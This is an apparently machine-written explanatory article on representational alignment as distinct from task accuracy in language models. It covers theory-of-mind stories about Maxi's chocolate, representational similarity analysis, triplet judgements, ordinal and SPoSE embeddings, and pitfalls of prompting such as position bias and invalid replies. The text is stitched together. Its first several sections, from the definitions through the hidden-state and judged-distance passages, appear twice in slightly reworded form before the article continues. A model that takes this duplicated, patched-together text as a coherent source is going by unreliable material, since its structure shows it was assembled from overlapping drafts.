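# Representational alignment as a measure separate from task accuracy in language models

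## What accuracy measures and what representational alignment measures

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems place the same items at similar relative distances. The systems can be two people, a monkey and a person, or a person and a language model (a neural network trained to predict text), and the items can be photographs, words or whole stories. Task accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly, with each question scored separately. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

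Two readers each read four very short stories. In the first, Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is away. In the second, Maxi stays in the kitchen and watches her move it. In the third, an accountant leaves a folder on her desk, and a colleague files it in a drawer while she is at lunch. In the fourth, she is sitting at her desk when he files it. For each story, the readers are asked where the object is now and where its owner will look for it. Both readers answer all eight questions correctly.

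The two readers then sort the four stories into two piles. The first reader separates the stories with mistaken owners from those with well-informed owners, while the second separates the kitchen stories from the office stories. They agree on only two of the six pairs of stories, since both separate the first story from the fourth and the second from the third. Both ways of sorting are reasonable, but the readers' identical quiz scores don't show this difference.

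### The stories

The question about where the owner will look tests theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to others and use those states to predict behaviour. The first Maxi story is a false-belief story because Maxi believes something the reader knows is untrue.

Beliefs can be about other beliefs, and the order of a belief is the depth of this nesting. The chocolate's location is a fact about the world and has order zero. Maxi's belief about the location has order one, and his mother's belief about his belief has order two. In the simple version of the story, "the blue cupboard" answers both the first-order and second-order questions, so a reader could get the second-order one right by answering the first-order one. The answers differ if Maxi sees the move through the window and his mother does not notice him. He then believes that the chocolate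 is in the green cupboard, but she believes that he thinks it is in the blue one.

The same research also uses irony and faux pas stories. In an irony story, a character might walk in from a downpour and remark on the lovely weather. The reader must infer that she believes the opposite and intends her listener to notice. In a faux pas story, someone says something hurtful without knowing the fact that makes it hurtful. For example, a guest calls the curtains hideous when the host has just chosen them. The reader must infer that the guest did not know this and that the host minds anyway.

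### One measure with an answer key and one without

For $m$ questions, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_k = \text{key}_k],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every term concerns a single question, and no term anywhere compares one story with another. Alignment is about nothing except such comparisons. Forty stories give 780 pairs, each pair has a distance in each of the two systems, and the alignment score expresses how well the two sets of distances agree.

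Representational alignment is measured against a second system rather than an answer key, so the score changes if a researcher swaps that system for another, even though the model under test stays the same. When the second system is a group of people, researchers have to decide which people to include. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), a survey that spans cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, points to individual differences even in how people organise a category as ordinary as animals. Scores also depend on the instructions people receive. The second reader above might have sorted by belief if anyone had mentioned beliefs. A low alignment score is therefore a poor measure of error.

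Another weakness of accuracy is that a model can reach a correct answer in several ways. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with Maxi. A model may answer correctly because it keeps track of Maxi's belief about where his chocolate is, because the test and its answers were in its training data, or because a surface cue happens to coincide with the right answer. Researchers narrow down the explanation by altering the story. If the cupboard doors are transparent, Maxi can see where his chocolate went, and a model that has merely learned the usual answer will get it wrong. According to the textbook, the strongest models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but simple changes to the test format can still make them fail. Failures are ambiguous too, since a model may have the relevant information but answer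 incorrectly because of the format in which it has to reply.

Good test design helps here because the two Maxi stories differ only in whether Maxi sees the move. A reader who answers both correctly must have registered that difference somehow. The reader who sorted the stories into kitchen and office piles also registered the difference, but did not sort by it.

### Hidden states and activation distances

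Piles are a crude way to measure how a system groups things, and with a language model a researcher can also examine the internal computation. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. In the models discussed here, the hidden state depends on the token and the text before it, so the same word gets different hidden states in different stories.

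Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a story of 200 tokens yields 6,400 vectors. Anyone who wants a single vector for the story has to choose a layer and then choose a token, or average over several, and these choices affect the result.

Once each story has one vector, activation distances follow directly. They are distances that a researcher computes between hidden states, without asking the model anything about similarity. A common choice starts from the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$,

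$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

and takes one minus this value as the distance. There is a known nuisance: hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so that almost any two of them look alike. Subtracting the average vector first helps.

A model "represents two stories as similar", in this sense, when their vectors are close together compared with those of other pairs. This does not imply that the model would call the stories similar if asked. A distance matrix, which is a table of all the pairwise distances, shows what *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes as the distinctions that a representation emphasises and those that it de-emphasises. A de-emphasised distinction can still be present. For example, the vectors for two kitchen stories can be very close together while the small difference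 between them still records whether Maxi saw the move.

### Judged distances

The other method infers the distances between items from answers. A researcher asks a person or a model which of several items belong together, for instance with a triplet judgement, in which the respondent picks the odd one out of three. From many such choices, the researcher infers how far apart the items are. These judged distances are the usual kind for people and the only kind available for a commercial model whose developer keeps its hidden states private. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research centre in Cambridge, also lists how often people confuse two items and how quickly they choose between them as data for inferring distances.

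*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's judged distances match its activation distances, in which case researchers could use whichever was easier to obtain. It covered eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 common English nouns. A forced-choice task gave the model a cue word and 16 candidates, and the model picked the two most related to the cue. This was repeated 313 times per cue with new candidates, until every other word in the vocabulary had appeared with that cue once. Two words counted as similar if the model made similar picks for them. In a second task, free association, the model was given only the cue and produced five words of its own.

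The forced-choice similarities correlated with the hidden-state similarities at .43, averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the vectors. For free association, the correlation was .18. A correlation of .43 is well above zero, but it corresponds to less than a fifth of the variance. The match was even looser among nearest neighbours. On average, only one of a word's five nearest neighbours in hidden-state space was also among its five nearest by forced choice.

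## What accuracy measures and what representational alignment measures

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems place the same items at similar relative distances. The systems can be two people, a monkey and a person, or a person and a language model (a neural network trained to predict text), and the items can be photographs, words or whole stories. Task accuracy, the more familiar measure, is the share of questions a system answers correctly, with each question scored separately. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

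Two readers each read four short stories and correctly answer two questions about each: where the object is now, and where its owner will look for it. In the first story, Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is away. The second is the same, except that Maxi watches her move it. In the third, an accountant leaves a folder on her desk, and a colleague files it in a drawer while she is at lunch. In the fourth, she is sitting at her desk when he files it.

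The two readers then sort the four stories into two piles. One separates the stories with mistaken owners from those with well-informed owners, and the other separates the kitchen stories from the office stories. They agree about only two of the six pairs of stories (both keep the first apart from the fourth, and the second apart from the third). Neither has made a mistake, since both ways of sorting are sensible. The readers got identical quiz scores, so the scores could not show that they group the stories differently.

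### The stories

The question about where the owner will look tests theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The first Maxi story is a false-belief story because Maxi believes something the reader knows is untrue.

Beliefs can be about other beliefs, and the order of a belief is the depth of this nesting. The chocolate's actual location is a fact of order zero. Maxi's belief about its location has order one, and his mother's belief about his belief has order two. In the simple version of the story, "the blue cupboard" answers both belief questions, so a reader could get the second-order question right by answering the first-order one. The answers differ if Maxi sees the move through the window and his mother does not notice him. He then believes that the chocolate is in the green cupboard, while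 she believes that he thinks it is in the blue one.

The same research includes irony and faux pas stories. In an irony story, a character might walk in from a downpour and remark on the lovely weather. The reader must infer that she believes the opposite of what she says and means her listener to notice. In a faux pas story, someone says something hurtful without knowing the fact that makes it hurtful. For example, a guest calls the curtains hideous when the host has just chosen them. The reader must infer that the guest did not know and that the host minds anyway.

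### One measure with an answer key and one without

For $m$ questions, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_k = \text{key}_k],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every term concerns a single question, and no term compares one story with another. Alignment is about nothing except such comparisons. Forty stories give 780 pairs, each pair has a distance in each of the two systems, and the alignment score expresses how well the two sets of distances agree.

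Representational alignment has no answer key, so a low score is not an error rate. The score compares the model with a second system, and replacing that system changes the score even though the model stays the same. If the second system is people, the researcher has to choose which people. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), a survey spanning cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, points to individual differences even in how people represent a category as ordinary as animals. The instructions people receive matter too. The reader who sorted by kitchen and office might have sorted by belief if anyone had mentioned beliefs.

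Accuracy has a different weakness, because a model can reach a correct answer in several ways. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with the Maxi story. A model may answer correctly because it keeps track of Maxi's belief, because the test and its answers were in its training data, or because a surface cue coincides with the right answer. Researchers narrow this down by altering the story. If the cupboard doors are transparent, Maxi can see where his chocolate went, and a model that has merely learned the usual answer will get it wrong. The textbook reports that the strongest models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that simple changes to the test format can still cause errors. Failures are ambiguous too, since a model may hold the relevant information but fail to give it in the required format.

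Good test design helps here because the two Maxi stories differ only in whether Maxi sees the move. A reader who answers correctly on both must have registered that difference somehow. The kitchen-and-office reader registered it too, but did not use it to sort the stories into piles.

### Hidden states and activation distances

Sorting things into piles shows only roughly how a system groups them. With a language model, a researcher can also look inside the system. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. In the models discussed here, the hidden state reflects the token and the text before it, so the same word gets different hidden states in different stories.

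Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, so a 200-token story yields 6,400 vectors. Getting a single vector for the story requires choosing a layer and then either choosing a token or averaging over several. The results can depend a good deal on these choices.

Once each story has one vector, activation distances follow directly. They are distances that a researcher computes between hidden states, without asking the model anything about similarity. A common choice starts from the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$,

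$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

and takes one minus this value as the distance. There is a known nuisance: hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so that almost any two of them look alike. Subtracting the average vector first helps.

In this sense, a model "represents two stories as similar" when their vectors are close together compared with those of other pairs. This does not imply that the model would call the stories similar if asked. A distance matrix, which lists the distance between every pair, shows which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it de-emphasises (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). A de-emphasised distinction can still be present. For example, the vectors for two kitchen stories can be almost identical while the small difference between them still encodes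 whether Maxi saw the move.

### Judged distances

A researcher can also give a person or a model several items and ask which belong together, for instance with a triplet judgement, which may ask for the odd one out of three. From many such choices, the researcher infers how far apart the items are. These judged distances are often the only kind available for a commercial model whose developer keeps its hidden states private, and they are the usual kind for people. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research centre in Cambridge, lists other data that can be used besides choices, including how often people confuse two items and how quickly they respond.

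*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compares judged and activation distances in eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using a vocabulary of 5,000 common English nouns. If the two matched for any given model, researchers could use whichever was easier to obtain. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word with 16 candidates and had to pick the two most related to it. Each cue had 313 trials, enough for every other word in the vocabulary to appear with it once. Two cue words counted as similar if the model made similar picks for them. In a separate free-association task, the model saw only the cue and produced five words of its own.

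Forced-choice similarities correlated with hidden-state similarities at .43, averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the vectors, while free-association similarities correlated with them at .18. A correlation of .43 corresponds to under a fifth of the variance. On average, only one of a word's five nearest neighbours in hidden-state space was also among its five nearest by forced choice. A model's hidden-state similarities were easier to predict from the pooled hidden-state similarities of the other seven models, which correlated with them at .74, than from its own choices.

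Some of this gap comes from measurement. Free association draws on an open vocabulary, so two cues rarely share many responses and the inferred similarities are noisy. A model also has no single set of activation distances, because they depend on how each word's vector is extracted. When Schiekiera and colleagues averaged a word's vectors over 50 natural sentences, the forced-choice correlation was .35, and when they took the vector from the task prompt it was .46. The best-matching layer also shifted, from about 72% of the way through the network with averaging to about 30% with the prompts that put the word in focus. The study used nouns rather than stories and left three-way comparisons to future work, so the .43 cannot be assumed to hold for triplet judgements about Maxi. For stories as well as nouns, though, a finding about judged distances is only partial evidence about activation distances,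 and vice versa.

### Three ways to match people

The claim that a model matches people can refer to its answers, its similarity choices or its internal organisation. A model matches human answers if it gives the same replies as people about where Maxi will look. It matches human similarity choices if it picks the same odd one out as people do, a test that compares the model's judged distances with theirs. It matches human internal organisation if distances between its hidden states resemble distances between patterns of brain activity in people taking in the same stories. The two readers with their piles agree in their answers but not in their similarity choices. The noun experiment shows that the similarities reflected in a single model's choices can differ from those in its hidden states.

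People's choices and their brain activity are also separate measurements, and it takes an experiment to establish how closely they are related. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* correlated people's similarity judgements about objects with brain recordings and found a fairly close link. The judgements corresponded to activity across large parts of the visual cortex, most strongly in ventral temporal and lateral occipital areas, and the correspondence appeared within 80 to 100 milliseconds of the picture being shown.

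Many studies of AI models mix the levels by comparing human choices with model activations. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Peterson and colleagues found significant correlations between people's judgements of how similar images were and the last-layer activations of image-recognition networks. Such a result shows how well a network's activations predict people's choices. It does not show what the network would choose, if it could choose, or how people's brains organise the images.

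### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists developed the tools for mapping human representations. In 1962 Roger Shepard showed how to recover a map of items from only the rank order of their similarities, a method called multidimensional scaling. Earlier versions had first needed the distances on a numerical scale, and *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* reports dissatisfaction with the assumptions behind that step. Shepard (1987) later took twelve sets of data on generalisation (the tendency to respond to one stimulus as if it were another) and plotted them against distance in such a "psychological space". The stimuli included circles of different sizes, consonants and, for pigeons, colours.

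In 1977, Amos Tversky proposed representing items as sets of features rather than points in space, with similarity depending on the features they share and the features they don't. Hahn and colleagues (2003) argue that both representations are too simple for things like sentences, whose parts stand in relations to one another. Their objection applies to stories about beliefs, since "Maxi thinks his mother knows" and "his mother thinks Maxi knows" contain the same elements but describe different situations.

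In 1970, Shepard and Susan Chipman had already suggested a partial solution to this problem, which was to compare the relations among items in one system with the relations among the same items in another, ignoring the format in which either system stores them. A person can represent a circle without anything round in her head, as long as she represents it as more similar to an ellipse than to a star. Neuroscientists needed such a method because nobody knew which unit of a computer model should correspond to which neuron or patch of brain tissue. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, proposed the method of that name (RSA), which compares two systems by correlating their distance matrices. An early application, described in *Representational maps in the brain*, used pictures of animate and inanimate objects to compare the inferior temporal cortex,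 a visual area, in monkeys and humans. The two were aligned, even though the monkey data came from single neurons and the human data from brain scans.

Machine-learning researchers have since adopted the same tools under a confusing number of names, which Sucholutsky and colleagues try to bring under one heading. Their survey notes that these methods do not settle whether two representations capture the same information about the world, and that better performance in image models does not guarantee better alignment with people. Similarly, the 2025 workshop paper *Representation-alignment in Theory-of-Mind tasks across Language Models and Agents* claims that language models correctly answer individual questions about stories involving characters' minds, yet group the stories by surface similarity of the text instead of by what the characters believe.

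## How triplet judgements become a distance matrix

To find out whether a system groups stories by belief or by setting, a researcher needs a distance for every pair of stories. A direct method is to show people two stories at a time and ask for a similarity score from 1 to 10, but people use such scales differently. One reader might give two false-belief stories an 8 and two kitchen stories a 6, while another gives the same pairs a 4 and a 3. They agree about which pair is more alike, but their scores are far apart, and averaging them gives more weight to the reader whose scores are more spread out. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) write in *Cat, Rat, Meow* that triplet tasks emerged because of this mismatch of scales. In a triplet judgement the respondent only picks which of three items are closer, and these two readers would pick the same ones.

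Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, report on a competition in which 46 teams built systems to judge the similarity of story summaries. Another problem with ratings, they point out, is that a short scale cannot separate pairs that are almost equally similar, and people struggle to use a long one consistently. But ratings are practical because a rater reads only two stories at a time, and the scores rank any number of pairs without further comparisons.

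### Two forms of the question

In the odd-one-out form, the respondent sees three items and picks the one that fits least. In the anchored form, the respondent picks which of two items is closer to a third, called the anchor.

The story competition used the anchored form. In an example from its guidelines, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds it and returns it. In one option, Brian loses his backpack and finds it himself. In the other, Alex loses his engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds it and returns it. Alex's story is the right choice according to the guidelines, even though a purse is arguably more like a backpack than a ring. Annotators had to judge theme, course of events and outcome, and ignore concrete details such as objects and settings.

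### A worked example with four stories

The four stories from the previous section illustrate how choices become distances. A and B are the kitchen stories, and C and D are the office stories. The owner has a false belief in A and C and a true one in B and D.

Four stories make four triplets. One respondent always sorts by belief and another always sorts by setting. In each triplet, each respondent keeps two stories together and rejects the third.

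| Triplet | Sorting by belief keeps together | Sorting by setting keeps together |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and C | A and B |
| A, B, D | B and D | A and B |
| A, C, D | A and C | C and D |
| B, C, D | B and D | C and D |

The distance between two stories is one minus the share of their triplets in which the respondent kept them together:

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\text{triplets in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ stayed together}}{\text{triplets that contain both } i \text{ and } j}.$$

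With four stories, every pair occurs in two triplets. A and C occur in ABC and ACD. The belief sorter kept them together both times, so their distance is 1 − 2/2 = 0. A and B occur in ABC and ABD, and the belief sorter separated them both times, so their distance is 1. The full matrix for sorting by belief is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (kitchen, false) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** (kitchen, true) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
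| **C** (office, false) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **D** (office, true) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For sorting by setting it is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (kitchen, false) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** (kitchen, true) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** (office, false) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** (office, true) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The respondents disagree on all four triplets, but their matrices still match for A with D and B with C, the two pairs that both readers kept apart in their piles. (The correlation between the matrices is −0.5.)

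Real respondents are less consistent, which produces values between 0 and 1. If the belief sorter slips once and groups A with B in the triplet ABC, the distances A–B and A–C both become 0.5. Pooling people also produces intermediate values. If half of a group sorts by belief and half by setting, the pooled distance is 0.5 for every pair that shares one of the two features and 1 for the other two pairs. This matrix describes nobody in the group, but a single reader who tossed a coin between belief and setting for each triplet would be expected to produce the same one, so a researcher who keeps only the pooled matrix can't tell the two cases apart.

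These distances are relative. Each triplet judgement keeps exactly one of three pairs together, so the average distance is always 2/3, whether the stories are nearly identical or have nothing in common. The distance between two stories also depends on which other stories are in the set. Suppose the researcher adds a story about a shipwreck that barely involves beliefs. Given A, B and the shipwreck story, even the belief sorter will probably keep the two Maxi stories together. That would reduce the distance between A and B from 1 to 0.67, although neither story has changed.

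An odd-one-out judgement gives two comparisons, while an anchored question gives only one. Rejecting B from the triplet ABC means that A and C are closer than A and B, and also closer than B and C. But an anchored question can force a choice that the odd-one-out form leaves open. If B is the anchor and A and C are the options, someone who sorts only by belief has no reason to prefer either, since A and C are both false-belief stories and B is not. Each of the four triplets allows three anchored questions, and for the belief sorter 4 of the resulting 12 are ties of this kind.

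Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, applied the method of the four-story example to 40 German nouns. They gave all 9,880 possible triplets to 40 participants as odd-one-out questions, then computed each pair's distance by averaging over the 38 triplets that contained it. The distances tracked how concrete or abstract the words were, although participants were not asked about concreteness.

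### When there are too many triplets to ask

A set of $n$ items has $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triplets, so 40 items have 9,880 triplets, 128 have 341,376, and 1,854 have just over a billion.

The last figure applies to THINGS, the collection of 1,854 everyday objects used in the previous section to compare similarity judgements with brain recordings. For that collection, 12,340 online participants made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices, which is less than half of one per cent of the possible triplets. An average pair of objects came up only about eight times, so counting how often participants kept a pair together would give a very rough distance for most pairs.

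Researchers therefore fit a map to the answers, giving each item a position in a space with a modest number of dimensions. An algorithm adjusts the positions until they account for the choices as well as possible. Judgements about some pairs then help determine the distances between others. If people put a lion close to a tiger and a tiger close to a leopard, the lion cannot be far from the leopard on the map, even if nobody compared the two.

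Ordinal embedding fits such a map to anchored answers. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, describe the choice as a noisy one. If $i$ is the anchor and $D$ stands for squared distance on the map, the probability that the respondent picks $j$ over $k$ is

$$\Pr(j \text{ over } k \mid \text{anchor } i) = f(D_{ik} - D_{ij}), \qquad f(0) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

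where $f$ is a rising curve. Two options at equal distances from the anchor get a probability of one half each, and the further away $k$ is, the more likely the respondent is to pick $j$.

The algorithm looks for positions that make the actual answers probable by minimising a loss, the sum of $-\log$ of the probability of each answer. For example, with the logistic curve $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, if $k$'s squared distance from the anchor exceeds $j$'s by 2, the predicted probability of choosing $j$ is 88%. An answer of $j$ adds only 0.13 to the loss, but an answer of $k$ adds 2.13, so the algorithm moves the points mostly to fit answers that contradict the current map. Studdiford and colleagues used the crowd-kernel loss, which Tamuz and colleagues proposed in 2011 and which also penalises a map for the answers it makes improbable.

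Sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), the method behind the published THINGS map, starts from odd-one-out answers. Each item gets a list of numbers $x$, none of them below zero. The similarity of two items is their inner product, which comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The probability that the respondent keeps $i$ and $j$ together and rejects $k$ is

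$$\Pr(i,j \text{ together}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

Suppose the four stories are described by four dimensions, which represent a mistaken owner, an informed owner, a kitchen and an office. For a respondent who cares mostly about belief but a little about setting, the vectors might be $x_A = (2,0,1,0)$, $x_B = (0,2,1,0)$ and $x_C = (2,0,0,1)$. The similarity is then 4 for A and C, 1 for A and B, and 0 for B and C. With these values, the formula predicts that the respondent keeps A and C together about 94% of the time, A and B about 5%, and B and C less than 2%.

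SPoSE chooses the numbers that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{answers}} \log \Pr(\text{answer}) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{\text{items, dimensions}} x,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on the total of all the entries. The penalty pushes most entries to zero, so each item ends up with a few dimensions, which people can often put a name to. It also keeps the numbers finite. With a perfectly consistent belief sorter, larger and larger entries on the belief dimensions would go on improving the fit for ever.

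Either map can fill in the missing parts of the matrix. Ordinal embedding gives distances directly. SPoSE gives a probability for every triplet, including the ones nobody answered. Averaging a pair's probabilities over all third items estimates the share of triplets in which people would have kept the pair together.

Studdiford and colleagues estimate how many triplet judgements are enough with the rule $n \cdot d \cdot \log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ the number of dimensions. For 128 objects in 30 dimensions this is 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880, or about 26,900 of the 341,376 possible triplets. They collected 35,000 judgements from each model and held back a fifth to test the fit, which left 28,000 to fit the map.

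The rule is only approximate. The theory behind it covers randomly sampled triplets and items that fit into $d$ dimensions, and it establishes how the required number of triplets grows but leaves the researcher to choose the multiplying constant. An appendix to the same paper gives 31,288, using 29 dimensions, a different logarithm and a constant of 4. The rule is useless for small sets. For example, four stories in two dimensions would need 16 answers, but only 12 anchored questions exist.

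Studdiford and colleagues based their choice of the number of dimensions on the human THINGS map, in which 30 dimensions capture over 95% of the variation. When they refitted maps for three of the models with 20 to 30 dimensions, the maps predicted held-out answers about equally well throughout that range.

Their comparison sets a SPoSE map of people against crowd-kernel maps of models, so they also checked whether the choice of algorithm matters. They fitted both kinds of map to the same human judgements of 77 concepts. After rotation and rescaling, one map accounted for 99% of the variance in the other, which is good evidence that the choice hardly matters. But both fits used anchored judgements, so the check doesn't show that people's answers to the odd-one-out question would match those judgements.

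### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a model's choices is to put the question in a prompt. Studdiford and colleagues wrote "Which item is most similar to item_x: item_y or item_z?", with the names of three objects filled in, and told the model to reply only with the item's name. Each question was a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

They prefer prompting to hidden states for two reasons. Nobody has a general method for finding which part of a model holds its knowledge of concepts, and the right part may differ between model families. Prompting also gives models nearly the same test as people, although the THINGS participants saw photographs and the models read words. Linhardt and colleagues avoided that difference by using a data set in which people had also judged written words.

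A model's prompted answers can be inconsistent with one another. With A as the anchor, a model may choose B over C as more similar; with B as the anchor, it may choose C over A; and with C as the anchor, it may choose A over B. No set of distances satisfies all three answers, because A–B would have to be shorter than A–C, A–C shorter than B–C, and B–C shorter than A–B. An embedding algorithm will still return a map, so the held-back answers are needed to test it. If the map predicts them badly, the model's choices do not behave like distances.

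### Reading the choice off the hidden states

The alternative starts from activation distances. Linhardt and colleagues gave the model each word by itself, recorded a hidden state, and took the model's choice to be the option whose hidden state had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor's. For the odd-one-out form, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes computing all three pairwise similarities and choosing the item outside the closest pair. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) uses the inner product instead of the cosine, which gives long vectors more influence.

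Choices made this way cannot contradict one another because they all come from one set of vectors. They do lose information, since the researcher already has every activation distance but keeps only the choice in each triplet. Researchers do this because the human data also consist of choices, so agreement can be scored triplet by triplet without a complete human matrix.

The best layer differs between models. Linhardt and colleagues found that agreement with people rose fairly steadily until the last third of the layers in the small model OpenELM-1.1B, but had two peaks in Gemma2-2B. They took three vectors from every layer, one after each of its two internal steps and one from the running total that passes to the next layer, and reported the best score for each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this was the best of 96 scores. Choosing the best of so many vectors on the same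 triplets used to score them makes the reported score somewhat too high, while prompted answers don't get this advantage. Choosing the vector on half of the triplets and scoring it on the rest would remove the problem.

Linhardt and colleagues also subtracted the average vector at each layer, which slightly improved agreement with people in most cases. But this makes every distance depend on the whole set of items, much as the shipwreck story changed the distance between A and B.

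A word has only a few tokens, and Linhardt and colleagues used the hidden state of the last one. This is harder to do with stories. Only the last token's hidden state can reflect the complete text, but it also reflects how the text ends. If the kitchen stories end with "cupboard" and the office stories with "drawer", their last-token hidden states may differ for that reason alone. Giving every story the same closing sentence reduces this effect.

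Averaging over all tokens has a bias that is easier to miss. Stories A and B might share their first 30 words, up to the point where Maxi either leaves or stays. The vectors for that opening are then identical at every layer, because later words cannot affect them. If each story is 60 words long, half the vectors in the average are the same for A and B. The average will then favour grouping by setting, however well the model tracks beliefs, so an analysis that finds "surface similarity" in averaged vectors should be repeated with the last token's vector.

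Some researchers summarise the story before turning it into a vector. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, had GPT-5 extract each story's themes, actions and outcomes, then compared these using a separate embedding model, a network that turns a text into a single vector. On 100 story triplets, judgements based on these vectors matched those of human annotators 82% of the time, and GPT-5's direct judgements of the stories matched them 81% of the time. In the competition that Hatzel and colleagues describe, direct judgement did better, with the best system scoring 78% against 72% for the best vector-based system, which also used an extracted description of the plot. Summarising removes much of the surface detail, which helps a researcher who wants good similarity scores but makes the method unsuitable for testing whether a model's own hidden states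 group stories by that detail.

### Order, invalid answers, wording and ties

Both models and people can favour an option because of its position in the list. In the data that Linhardt and colleagues used, people had chosen the first-listed word in 70% of triplets because of how the data set was built. A model that always picked the first word would therefore have agreed with people 70% of the time. Linhardt and colleagues shuffled the options and averaged over three runs. When they compared the original order with the reverse, only the smaller Qwen models' results changed much.

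Evidence from other tasks suggests that position bias has shrunk but not disappeared. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer through all four positions of multiple-choice questions. When models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst position was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. When the models were told to think step by step, the gaps were 5.1, 1.5 and 3.6. Hatzel and colleagues found that the systems in their competition chose the first story about as often as they should have, and concluded that most modern models no longer have the bias. Their human annotators did have it, choosing the first story about 58% of the time.

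Even when the totals are balanced, individual answers may flip when the options are swapped. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between original machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. Models often chose the original in one order and the flawed version in the other, especially Claude Opus 4.6, a strong recent model. In 92% of the cases where Opus was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw, so most of these correct choices were not lucky guesses. For similarity questions, the safest course is to ask in both orders and, if the answer flips, count half a choice for each option. Otherwise, the order can decide the four anchored ties in the story example. If the kitchen story always comes first, a belief sorter that picks the first option in a tie will look partly like a setting sorter.

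Some replies contain no valid choice. The four OpenELM models that Linhardt and colleagues prompted almost never replied in the required form and scored zero, although choices derived from their hidden states matched the human majority nearly 80% of the time. Two small reasoning models sometimes looped until they reached the 2,000-token limit, which made 22% of answers invalid for one model and 7% for the other. Counting invalid replies as disagreement with people confuses a formatting failure with a difference in grouping. Excluding them leaves fewer answers for some pairs if the model fails mostly on certain kinds of triplet.

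Small changes of wording can have the same effect. People were originally asked only which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Most models scored around zero on that question because they replied in ways that the scoring rule rejected, and the full prompt had to forbid whole sentences and repetition of the anchor. With stories, the researcher also has to label the options, because a model can't sensibly repeat a whole story as it can a noun. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, tested seven models on a task adapted from a board game, in which the model picks one clue from a short menu to describe a hidden pair of objects. With labelled options, the models' choices stayed the same after reshuffling no more often than chance would predict. The study is a single-author preprint on a rather unusual task, but it is reason enough to test the labels before trusting a distance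 matrix built from stories.

Reshuffling cannot establish what a consistent model is responding to. In the four-story example, the sorter that groups by setting is also perfectly consistent. With a scoring method that did not rely on labels, all the models in Huynh's study responded reliably to the item they were given, but in 8 of 21 combinations of model and scoring rule, their position on the scale the task was built to measure was indistinguishable from random choice.

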